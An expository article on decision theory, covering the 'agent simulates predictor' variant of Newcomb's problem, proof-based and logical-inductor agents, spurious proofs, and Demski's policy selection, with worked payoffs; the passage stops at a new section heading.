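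Both agents in the top row take one box, but only the fast one is rewarded for it. In this version, an agent that carries out a long calculation loses the reward even if it ignores the result, because it runs too long for the predictor to predict it. The problem is still much less arbitrary than one that rewards alphabetical order. The payoffs depend only on the choice and the running time, and an agent that can reason about its own running time could choose both. Reaching the same choice sooner also never lowers the payoff.

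Yudkowsky and Soares ask for slightly more than one-boxing. Their predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box, "so long as you one-box predictably". With a near-perfect predictor, the need to be predictable adds almost nothing, since nearly all one-boxers are predictable. With a weak predictor, it becomes a separate requirement. An agent can meet it by choosing in a way the predictor can follow, so it has some control over the outcome, but it has to consider how it chooses as well as whether to take one box or both.

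Slepnev agreed with Leong that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless agents, based on single-player games, programs that can consult an imaginary device that tells whether any given program ever stops, and formulas in a logic about provability. Drescher's problem fits none of these classes. They also exclude ordinary programs with limited running time, and Slepnev left open whether someone could find a better definition that included them. His agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the problem is about limits on computing, which the existing definitions don't account for.

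A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* had already gone further and called the problem ill-posed. In the commenter's framework, a predictor is allowed to simulate an agent's strategy (its mapping from observations to decisions) but not the decision theory that produced it. This restriction removes the problem by definition, but it doesn't help an agent whose partner knows which decision theory the agent follows. A partner with little computing time may have no other basis for predicting the agent.

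Dai instead counts a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. On his account, Newcomb's problem distils the prisoner's dilemma, which captures something essential about cooperation. He sees Drescher's problem as distilling a game in which a person and a far better predictor divide ten dollars, and that game captures something essential about bargaining. Another participant objected mainly to predictors that could not exist, such as one that never makes a mistake. By that measure, Drescher's problem is more realistic than Newcomb's problem, because its predictor needs only a rough understanding of the agent.

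Dai's test seems more useful for acausal trade. A trading partner with less computing time can foresee some ways of deciding and not others. Calling this unfair may excuse a decision theory's failure, but it won't make the partner cooperate. The stricter definition is useful for working out which problems a single general theory could be expected to solve.

### The same problem many times over

One reply to Leong was that the problem becomes fair when it is part of a long series. Each instance allows more computing time than the last, so both sides can work out what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, which can learn from patterns, so it will eventually learn any policy the agent keeps to, however complicated the agent's program is. In the long run, only the policy affects the payoff, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares required for fairness. The problem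 also counts as fair under asymptotic decision theory, a later formal proposal.

Repetition gives the agent a new reason to take one box. Its choice in this round still can't change this round's prediction, but it does teach the predictor what to expect. The simplest case is a predictor that fills the next round's box if the agent takes one box in this round. Let γ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar in the next round. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, so one-boxing is better when

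γ × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or γ > 0.001.

Almost any agent that cares about the future meets this condition. With γ at 0.9, taking both boxes would gain the agent $1,000 but lose it $900,000 in present value. An agent that calculates the current prediction perfectly will still take one box, because knowing the prediction doesn't weaken this argument. Its choice in one round has a causal effect on later rounds, which gives it a reason to take one box that logical correlation could not provide within a single round.

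Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, and Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents that learn from experience, disagreed about what happens when this incentive fails. If γ is 0.0005, a million dollars in the next round is worth $500 to the agent today. Kosoy held that such an agent should take both boxes because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. She argued that, by that preference, any agent that one-boxed in some rounds would do worse.

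Demski thought this misdescribed the loss. Suppose the agent and the predictor can both think for a while before the first round, and the predictor is already likely to be right in that round. An agent that would predictably take one box then gets $1,000,000 immediately, while one that would take both gets $1,000. Preferring earlier or later rewards can't justify the difference, because both payments come in the same round. In Demski's view, the two-boxer can look at the one-boxer's policy and regret not having it, and a good theory of learning should account for that regret.

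The disagreement is largely about where the opening prediction comes from. Demski accepted that if it is random or fixed, and the predictor improves only by watching the agent play, an agent that discounts the future steeply enough should take both boxes. His own case requires a predictor that learns about the agent without playing any rounds, by examining its program and working through similar problems. Kosoy doubted that such a predictor could be reliable against a much stronger agent, which could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. His answer seems right in Newcomb's problem, where an agent known to defy predictions can't count on finding the box full.

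Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right in the first round. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and it would then also learn that one-boxing leads predictors to fill the box. She was interested in agents that start out ignorant, which must care enough about the future to have time to learn.

The final round poses a similar difficulty even for a patient agent. If the agent knows that it will never face another such problem, its choice can't earn it anything later, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this with very little computing, and leaves the last box empty. Demski pointed out that the loss then tends to spread to earlier rounds. Since the last box will be empty whatever the agent does in the second-to-last round, the agent has no reason to take one box there either, and the same argument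 applies to the round before that. Over ten rounds without discounting, an agent that reasons this way against a predictor that foresees it gets $10,000 in all, while a predictable one-boxer would get $10 million. A predictor that merely predicted that the agent would repeat its previous choice would not cause this collapse, because taking one box in any round except the last would still fill the next box.

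Many acausal trades would be final rounds in this sense, since the partners may have no further dealings. Demski suggested letting the agent decide while it is still thinking. A much slower predictor can't follow all of the agent's deliberation, but it may be able to follow the beginning. If the agent commits to taking one box at that stage, the predictor can see the commitment, and the agent can go on refining its other beliefs afterwards. The agent could learn when deciding early helps by spending the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, random problems, treating each one as if it were the only one. It might notice that being predictable often helps. Demski conceded that it might notice too late, and that its best remaining choice would then probably be to take both boxes.

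Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched how a learning agent might do it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate it. If the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to follow, the simulation succeeds and the predictor plays the move it expects from the agent. If the simulation fails, the predictor may defect. The agent can learn that when it runs only programs the predictor can follow and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. With the payoffs used earlier, this guarantees the agent 3 in each round, the most it can get if the predictor can't be exploited.

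The agent may also learn exactly how the predictor's move follows from the agent's own state. But it can't tell from this what that state will be, so the knowledge guarantees it only the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. The agent therefore settles on cooperation. In this model, running a computationally demanding program is an action whose consequences the agent can learn, so it can discover that some calculations aren't worth running.

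## Agents and predictors that reason by mathematical proof

Agents have a reason to be predictable when rounds repeat, but a single trade has no earlier rounds to learn from. Another line of work models the agent and the predictor in a single round as programs that search for mathematical proofs. Researchers can then work out exactly what each program can prove about the other, and which conclusion leads the agent to take both boxes.

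### Searching from the best payoff down

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a compact version of such an agent. The agent has a description of its environment and its own program, and a list of possible outcomes ranked from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each policy in turn to see whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the statement "if my program outputs this policy, I get this outcome". It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. If it finds none for that outcome, it moves to the next one. If it finds none for any outcome, it adopts the alphabetically first policy.

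Their worked example is a case of blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's code and could release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can disable the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent could therefore lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. It first looks for a policy that provably costs nothing. Paying doesn't qualify, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. The agent therefore refuses, since the researcher's copy would refuse too and the researcher wouldn't release the virus. The agent needs no separate procedure for finding copies of itself, because a proof that connects its output to the outcome must account for any copies.

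Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of a good choice, not as a practical program. It assumes that the agent can always tell whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can do. They also warn that the necessary proofs may not exist when others in the environment are searching for proofs about the agent, as a predictor in Newcomb's problem may be.

### LaVictoire's two cases

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire used PA and ZFC to build the two formal models that separate computing time from strength of axioms. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. ZFC proves that PA is sound, but PA cannot prove that ZFC is even consistent.

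Both cases rest on a lemma. Suppose a program always outputs 1 or 2, and ZFC has a proof, about log N in length, that the program finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about that length that the program outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that it outputs 1.

If PA proves that the output is 1, then it is 1, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the output is 1, then a full record of the run is a finite calculation that PA can check line by line, so PA proves that the output is 1. The ZFC proof can be so short because it only has to show that this record exists, not contain it. A commenter pointed out that the PA proof would be longer than LaVictoire had assumed, because it has to describe the machine's memory at every step. The extra length makes no difference here, since whichever party uses PA may search proofs of any length.

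Let A be the agent's choice, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and let U be its payoff in dollars. In the case that LaVictoire calls "agent trusts predictor", the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N. It looks for a proof that one of its choices yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and acts on the first it finds. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. The predictor goes through PA proofs until it finds one that settles what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box if that proof is of one-boxing, and otherwise leaves it empty. For a large enough N, the argument runs as follows:

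1. The agent's program always finishes, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which is also the condition for a full box.
2. ZFC therefore proves both A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000.
3. The agent looks for a way to get $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays this much, it would take both boxes and receive only $1,000, so ZFC would have contradicted itself. A proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 would lead to a contradiction in the same way. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, this search fails.
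4. The agent looks for $1,000,000 and finds the proof for one-boxing. It takes one box.
5. The agent's run was finite, so PA can prove that it took one box. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

In the other case, "agent simulates predictor", the two swap methods, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all PA proofs. The predictor's program is now the one that always finishes, so the lemma applies to the prediction, which is "one box" if and only if PA proves that it is.

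Suppose the prediction is "one box". Then PA proves that the box is full and that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. This outcome is at the top of the agent's list, so the agent takes both boxes. If the prediction is "two boxes", PA proves that the box is empty and that two-boxing pays $1,000, and it proves no higher payoff for either choice. The agent again takes both. ZFC can express this whole argument in a short proof. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

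| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to length N | PA, no limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, no limit | ZFC, up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Slepnev pointed out that the losing case is very close to the version he had published in 2011, and LaVictoire agreed.

### Vouching for the predictor's proofs

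The ZFC agent wins because it can prove that the predictor's proofs are never wrong. If the predictor has proved that the agent takes one box, then the agent takes one box, so it cannot take both boxes and find the opaque one full. The PA agent can't prove anything like this about a predictor that uses ZFC. It can work out what the predictor concluded, and therefore what is in the box, but it cannot infer "I will do this" from "the predictor proved that I will do this".

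This is mildly encouraging for a trading partner with less computing time. The ZFC agent can't run its predictor's search to the end, but it knows enough about the predictor to rely on it. However, the two cases differ in computing time as well as in axioms. The predictor that fills the box can search without a time limit, which makes that case more like ordinary Newcomb's problem than Drescher's. If the predictor could check only short PA proofs and the agent's decision took a long calculation, the predictor might find no proof and leave the box empty. An agent with time to discover this would take both boxes, even if it knew PA was sound.

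One commenter suggested that the PA agent may be right to take both boxes, since it doesn't know that ZFC is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a predictor relying on one might find a "proof" that an agent will one-box when it in fact takes both boxes, and that agent would collect $1,001,000. The commenter was still uneasy that the PA agent proves one-boxing would yield nothing but doesn't prove it would yield a million. An agent that was merely unsure of its predictor should be able to prove neither, while an agent whose proofs about choices it doesn't make were meaningless might be expected to prove both.

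A smaller example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* supports this unease. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. If the agent did take action 1, PA would prove that action 1 pays 10 and, by checking the proof the agent had found, that the agent takes it. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is a theorem, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Yet PA is consistent, as far as anyone can tell, and a program that simply took action 1 would get 10. The author concludes that the theorem doesn't describe a real consequence of the action, and that intuition is the better guide here. The same seems true of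 the PA agent's theorem that one-boxing yields nothing.

Weak axioms can also be a handicap for the predictor. Imagine two worlds, each with a predictor that uses PA. One world turns out well if PA proves that the agent takes action *a*, and the other if PA proves that it takes action *b*. A program with a fixed action can win in either world. But no agent that decides purely by checking what PA proves can win in both:

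1. If PA were inconsistent, every check would succeed, and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds.
2. So if the agent acts differently in the two worlds, PA must be consistent.
3. To win in both, the agent would need PA to prove that it acts differently in them.
4. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do unless it is inconsistent.

Both sides have enough computing time here. According to a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, the obstacle disappears if the predictors use PA+100. This is PA with a hundred extra axioms, which state that PA is consistent, that PA with this first axiom is consistent, and so on. But as the post's title indicates, even PA+100 cannot predict every agent that searches for proofs ("modal UDT" is a version of such an agent in the logic of provability). The post suggests giving the predictor all true statements up to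 some level of logical complexity.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which LaVictoire wrote up from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, restates the two cases using such a system, called PA+Π1. Its axioms include every true statement of the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check φ(n) for any given n. One of these is the statement that PA is consistent, since it amounts to saying that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No program could list all these axioms. Having them is like having an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops.

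Let φ be any statement built from statements of this form with "and", "or" and "not". By the matching lemma, ZFC proves the equivalence "φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ". Soundness again gives one direction. For the other, suppose that φ is true. Each true "for every n" statement in φ is an axiom of PA+Π1. If such a statement is false, some number is an exception, and PA can prove the denial by checking that number. The lemma applies to statements about the agent's choice, because that choice depends only on which proofs exist.

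The results are the same as before. An agent with an oracle for ZFC takes one box when its predictor has the more powerful oracle for PA+Π1. If they swap oracles, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. This version needs no limits on proof length, so the outcome can't depend on how those limits are set, but nobody could build the agent or the predictor.

### True statements that mislead

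In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that proves it won't take some action can therefore prove that the action would lead to any payoff at all. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always outputs "Low" in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the program never outputs Medium, so it also proves that if the program outputs Medium, it gets 3. A search for the program's best option may then return Medium.

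Their agent escapes this problem when it evaluates itself. If PA proved that the agent would not adopt a certain policy, PA would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would find that proof at the start of its search and adopt the policy, and PA would have proved a contradiction. So as long as PA is consistent, it can't rule out any of the agent's policies. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

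This protection depends on the agent searching without limit from the best outcome down. Vladimir Nesov (2012) explains in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that an agent that acts on the first proofs it finds doesn't have it. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000 are true of every agent. But if the agent takes both boxes, A = 1 → U = 0 is also true. Suppose the agent happens to prove this statement first, along with A = 2 → U = 1,000. It compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes, which makes the absurd statement true. The agent's reasoning is valid throughout, but it receives $999,000 less than it would have by taking one box.

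Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the danger of such "spurious" proofs, and Slepnev then constructed an agent that falls for one, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program, the proof searcher, hands it a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". The searcher looks only for a proof of X:

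1. If X is provable, the searcher finds a proof and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1.
3. X is then true. Action 1 did yield 5, and the claim about other actions can't be false, because the agent took none of them.
4. So the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. X is therefore provable, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

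Even a searcher that isn't malicious could do this by accident. Slepnev imagines adding a long, complicated calculation to the branch that pays 10. The straightforward proof that this branch is better must now follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay short. A searcher designed to start with actions likely to have shorter proofs could then find the spurious one.

### The diagonal step

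Nesov's remedy uses a trick from the halting problem. No program can predict, for every program, whether it ever stops. If such a predictor existed, someone could write an agent that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

An agent can add a *diagonal step* to its reasoning. Before it decides, it checks for each action whether it can prove that it won't take that action, and if it finds a proof, it takes the action. An agent whose reasoning is sound never acts on this rule, because doing so would mean that it had proved something false. The rule therefore guarantees that the agent can't prove in advance that it won't take an action, and so can't use such a proof to derive absurd payoffs for the actions it doesn't take.

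With an oracle that says what is provable, the agent can make this check for all proofs at once. An ordinary program can't, but it only needs to avoid predicting its decision before making it. Let L be the length of the longer of the two straightforward proofs about Newcomb's problem, which don't depend on how the agent works. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length will have decided by the time it reaches length L.

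Now suppose that it also found a proof of A = 1 → U = 0 by then. A = 1 would imply both U = 0 and U = 1,000,000, so the two proofs combine into a proof that the agent won't take one box. The combined proof is only a little longer than 2L. If the diagonal step covers proofs of that length, the agent would find the combined proof and respond by taking one box. The system would then have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The agent therefore can't find a proof of A = 1 → U = 0 in time to affect its decision. If L were 500 lines, the diagonal step would have to cover proofs of slightly more than 1,000 lines.

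A commenter pointed out that the length of the guarded search is part of the agent's program, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would then require a still longer search. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but it doesn't in his example because the two straightforward proofs never mention the agent's program. In other problems, the designer would need a value of L that still holds after extending the search.

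The diagonal step also allows cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, it stops an agent from proving "I will cooperate", but the agent may still prove "if I cooperate, the other player will cooperate". If the agent can also prove that the other player will defect if it defects, it can choose to cooperate.

### Keeping the prediction out of reach

In Drescher's problem, the agent does worse if it derives the predictor's answer, and the weaker predictor can't stop it. Nesov therefore proposed that the agent should prevent itself from deriving the answer.

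His proposal first changes the predictor so that it looks only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that this change might be enough by itself, because it makes the predictor resemble the programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The simplest of those programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two such programs play each other, a version of Löb's theorem ensures that each finds its proof and cooperates, even if their code differs. Slepnev doubted the comparison because an updateless agent would still look for the best payoff it could prove, and so would take both boxes as before. To get the same kind of cooperation, the agent would have to limit the proofs it looks for, as the predictor does.

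Nesov's rule places a different limit on the agent. The agent takes both boxes if it derives, within its first M steps of reasoning, that the predictor expects one-boxing. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing because it has proved that the agent will take one box. Then the agent does take one box. It would have taken both if it had derived the prediction that quickly, so it can't derive the prediction within M steps.

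The rule doesn't prevent the agent from deriving the *conditional* statement "if I take one box, the predictor expects one-boxing". This is enough to show that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Nesov hoped that the agent would find this statement and act on it at once, after so little reasoning that even the weak predictor could follow it.

The agent's rule tells it to take both boxes when it foresees a prediction of one-boxing. Slepnev asked whether this would lead the predictor to expect two-boxing. Nesov replied that the predictor is supposed to expect one-boxing, and that the rule only keeps the agent from learning this too soon. Dai objected that if the predictor outputs "one box", a record of its run proves this, and the length of that proof is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks every proof up to a generous limit must find it. Dai couldn't see how the diagonal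 step could prevent that without changing the predictor's answer.

Nesov's answer was that the agent stops before it simulates the predictor. For illustration, suppose the agent could take a million steps, the predictor runs for 1,000, and the agent would need 5,000 to check a record of the predictor's run. If the agent finds the conditional statement within 200 steps and immediately takes one box, it stops long before it could finish that check. M, the number of guarded steps, can then be very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take.

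This answers Dai's objection only if the conditional statement has a short proof, which is hard to establish. The predictor expects one-boxing only if it can follow the agent's reasoning, and the agent keeps its reasoning short only if it can quickly prove that the predictor will follow it. Löb's theorem sometimes makes a proof possible despite this kind of circularity. One commenter sketched such an argument for Drescher's problem, but didn't work out whether the proofs would fit within the predictor's limit.

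Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should avoid deriving, a problem he thought might make the whole approach unworkable. Nesov acknowledged that he was not proposing a complete decision procedure. He suggested that the agent might avoid deriving all sorts of events outright, while remaining able to derive them given its own choice. He saw this as a possible definition of controlling an event, and an agent would want to control as many events as possible. But an agent that applied the rule this broadly would give up its wins in games like rock-paper-scissors.

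Nesov listed as an open problem the task of proving that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one-boxing. Nobody appears to have proved this since. At the end of November 2026, LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page listed eight posts, and none of their titles indicated such a proof.

Another participant proposed a design meant to work without the ban on an agent knowing its own decision. The agent looks for parts of the world that provably give the same output as its own program, treats them all as one variable, and picks the value with the best result. If it could prove that the weak predictor's answer always equals its own choice, it would in effect set both to "one box". Slepnev had considered something similar and found that it could fail even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent might first find a description of the world that doesn't include its choice, such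 as "the payoff is $1,000". With nothing to choose between, it might take both boxes, which would make that description correct.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Alex Mennen's approach avoids the need for proof by letting the agent be uncertain about mathematics. The agent assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't settled, for example by using a logical inductor. It estimates its expected payoff assuming it takes each action, and it can choose early enough for the predictor to simulate the reasoning behind the choice. Mennen meant the algorithm to be about the simplest one that takes one box for good reasons.

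The difficulty arises when the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent. The agent may think those axioms are very probably consistent, but it can't prove it. A commenter asked whether the agent would then reliably take one box, and a way it could fail came up in the discussion that followed. The agent considers what would be true if it took both boxes. It might have blundered, but it trusts itself and thinks this extremely unlikely. A likelier explanation might be that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. If the predictor is of a kind that fills the box in that case, taking both boxes looks like evidence that the box is full and that the agent will get $1,001,000.

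How much self-trust this requires is easy to calculate. Let d be the probability that the agent takes both boxes and the predictor is inconsistent, so that the opaque box is full. Let e be the probability that the agent takes both boxes by mistake and the opaque box is empty. If these are the only ways in which it could take both boxes, its expected payoff from doing so is

(1,001,000 × d + 1,000 × e) / (d + e)

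One-boxing pays at most $1,000,000. The expected payoff from two-boxing is higher whenever d, the chance of the other possibility, is more than 999 times e, the chance of a blunder. If the agent puts e at one in a billion, it will two-box even if d is only one in a million. With the same d, an agent that thought it was more likely to blunder would take one box.

Mennen had no proof that the algorithm avoids this, and conceded that the problem was more serious than it first appeared. The algorithm seems to behave sensibly only if the agent doesn't trust itself too much. Mennen thought this would have terrible consequences when an agent has to make a series of decisions, since planning does little for an agent that can't count on its own later choices. A better algorithm would judge an action by what would follow from it, not by what taking it would reveal about the predictor, but Mennen had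 no coherent way to specify what that would mean.

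## Choosing a policy before computing the partner's choice

In 2017 Abram Demski described a specific procedure for an agent that commits to a policy early and then keeps computing. A logical inductor supplies the probabilities.

### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues define good beliefs about mathematics by analogy with a prediction market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm's probability for the statement at stage n is the price at which it will buy or sell a share, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that is a computer program with limited running time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum.

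Suppose an inductor kept setting a price of 60 cents on a share that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is odd, for one digit after another. About half the digits are odd, so a simple program could sell each share at 60 cents, pay out 50 cents on average and make 10 cents a share forever. The price therefore has to approach 50 cents, unless some quick calculation reveals the digits. Once the inductor has had time to compute a particular digit, the price of that share moves close to $1 or $0.

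These guarantees hold only in the long run. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that an inductor may at first lose money to all sorts of traders, and that its early beliefs can be almost anything.

### Two obstacles

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows two problems with the obvious way to use an inductor, which is to run it for as long as possible and take the action with the highest expected payoff.

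One obstacle is that an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose the agent must choose between $5 and $10, and a single trader holds most of the market's money. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. Each bet is void if its condition fails. The agent trusts the resulting prices and takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Garrabrant compares this to the spurious proofs that trap agents who reason by proof.

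A natural fix is to make the agent explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. If it sometimes takes the $10, the trader loses money on its bad bets. But exploring can be disastrous when one of the actions is dangerous, and an exploratory action may have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose the agent keeps the $5 or $10 that it takes, and also gets $100 if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Exploring therefore doesn't change the prediction, and the agent learns that taking the $10 always pays $5 more. It ends up taking the $10 nearly every time and misses the $100. The agent acts like a two-boxer here even though it has no more computing time than its predictor.

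The other obstacle is that the agent can't set aside what it has computed. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a very powerful predictor doesn't. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. Once the agent sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0, and if it sees a 0, it can't get the large reward, so it takes the $10 in both cases and averages $10. If the large reward is $100, a policy of taking $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1 would average (5 + 110)/2, or $57.50. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to bind itself to that policy.

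Garrabrant notes that poker is full of such situations, since a player who acts differently with a strong hand reveals it. Updateless decision theory handles them by judging policies using the agent's prior, its original beliefs. A logical inductor has no suitable prior, because its later beliefs don't follow from its earlier ones by the ordinary rules of probability. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to get around this, but it made the agent updateless about which axioms were true when the agent needed to be updateless about the results of calculations.

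### Judging strategies by a long series of problems

*Asymptotic decision theory*, the proposal under which Drescher's problem counts as fair, places each decision in an infinite sequence of similar ones. The agent chooses from a finite list of strategies and aims to do well in the limit. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* describes two failures of this theory. In each round, the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff under its latest beliefs. If the coin in counterfactual mugging is a digit of pi it has already calculated, it therefore expects no benefit from paying and refuses. When it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it also fails to learn the right connection between its own choice and the copy's.

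The same post proposes choosing the strategy with the best average payoff over the sequence. If each round uses a new digit of pi, an agent that pays $100 in half the rounds and collects $10,000 in the other half averages $4,950 per round, while an agent that refuses to pay averages $0. So the agent pays, even in a round where it knows the digit.

But the answer depends on the sequence. If it includes only the rounds in which the digit requires a payment, the agent loses an average of $100 by paying, though its situation in each round is the same. Somebody has to choose the sequence, much as somebody has to choose a prior. The method also fails if one early mistake can affect every later round, because the agent ignores such effects.

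### Early beliefs choose how to use late ones

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, drops the averaging and uses the inductor's own early ignorance. The agent runs the inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses the beliefs it has then to choose a policy. It goes on to stage n, and the policy turns the late beliefs into an action. In symbols, with m = f(n):

best(n) = argmax over p in Π(n) of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]

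action(n) = policy(n) applied to P_n

- n is the number of the problem the agent faces, and also the stage the inductor can reach before the agent has to act.
- f is a slowly growing function, such as the logarithm, that says how early to choose.
- Π(n) is the set of policies on offer. Each is a program that takes the late beliefs and returns an action.
- E_m is the expected value according to the beliefs at the early stage m.
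- U(x) is the agent's payoff in problem x.
- The two conditions after the bar restrict x to problems whose policy the agent chooses at stage m, and suppose that it chooses p.
- "argmax" picks out the p with the highest expected payoff.
- P_n is the whole set of beliefs at stage n.

The formula uses x instead of n because n can be enormous, and an early market may not yet have prices for statements about such a large number. Suppose f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. An agent facing any problem from number 1,048,576 to number 2,097,151 then chooses its policy at stage 20, by asking which policy would do best in a problem from that range. When the agent later applies the policy, its action can depend on the actual number.

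The policies may be very simple. One takes the action that looks best according to P_n, the obvious method described earlier. Another cooperates if P_n makes it likely that the other player will cooperate. Another takes one box regardless of P_n. Demski lets the set of policies grow slowly with n, so that it eventually includes the best policy. If the set grew too fast, the policy with the highest estimate would often be one that the early beliefs had overrated.

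In most rounds policy(n) is best(n), but occasionally the agent adopts a policy at random. The agent can't predict this choice from its beliefs at stage f(n), but a predictor that computes far enough past that stage can. This addresses the problem Garrabrant found with exploration. When the agent tries a two-boxing policy, the predictor foresees it and leaves the box empty, so the agent learns how much it loses by two-boxing.

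Dai's 2009 agent had to accept whatever its "mathematical intuition" returned, whereas Demski's agent chooses how to respond to the result before running the calculation. Paul Christiano remarked that this seemed very close to UDT2, an informal version of updateless theory in which the agent also decides how long to think before choosing its policy. Demski replied that policy selection is precisely defined and only mostly updateless, with f determining how updateless it is.

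### The weak predictor again

In this setting, the predictor in Drescher's problem runs the inductor to stage g(n), which is below n but far above f(n), the stage at which the agent chooses its policy. The agent can therefore compute the prediction before it acts, but not before it chooses its policy. For example, if n is 1,048,576, the predictor might stop at stage 1,024, the square root of n, and the agent might choose its policy at stage 20.

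1. At stage 20 the agent can't yet compute the prediction. If it has learned anything from smaller problems of the same kind, it has learned that one-boxing policies go with full boxes and two-boxing policies with empty ones.
2. A policy of taking one box therefore has an expected payoff of about $1,000,000, and a policy of taking both has one of about $1,000. The agent adopts the one-boxing policy.
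3. The predictor repeats the agent's first 20 stages, finds the policy and fills the box.
4. The agent runs on to stage 1,048,576 and becomes certain that the box is full. Its policy makes no use of this, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

The predictor in Demski's post has only probabilities, so it needs a rule for turning them into a decision about the box. It might fill the box if it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing. The agent can then take both boxes occasionally without losing the million. If it takes one box with probability q, and q is high enough for the box to be full, its average payoff is

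q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000q

At q = 0.95 this comes to $1,000,050.

| Chance of taking one box | Opaque box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full | $1,000,000 |
| 95.1% | Full | $1,000,049 |
| 90% | Empty | $100 |
| 0% | Empty | $1,000 |

The best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $50 more than always taking one box. The agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't compute, or the predictor would know in advance when the agent will take both. An agent at all unsure of the cutoff would do better to take one box every time, because a slight misjudgement would cost almost the whole million.

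Another predictor might put money in the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take only that box. If it correctly judges this probability, q, the box holds q × $1,000,000 and the agent averages $1,000 + $999,000q. Each percentage point of reliability is then worth $9,990, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

### Logical time

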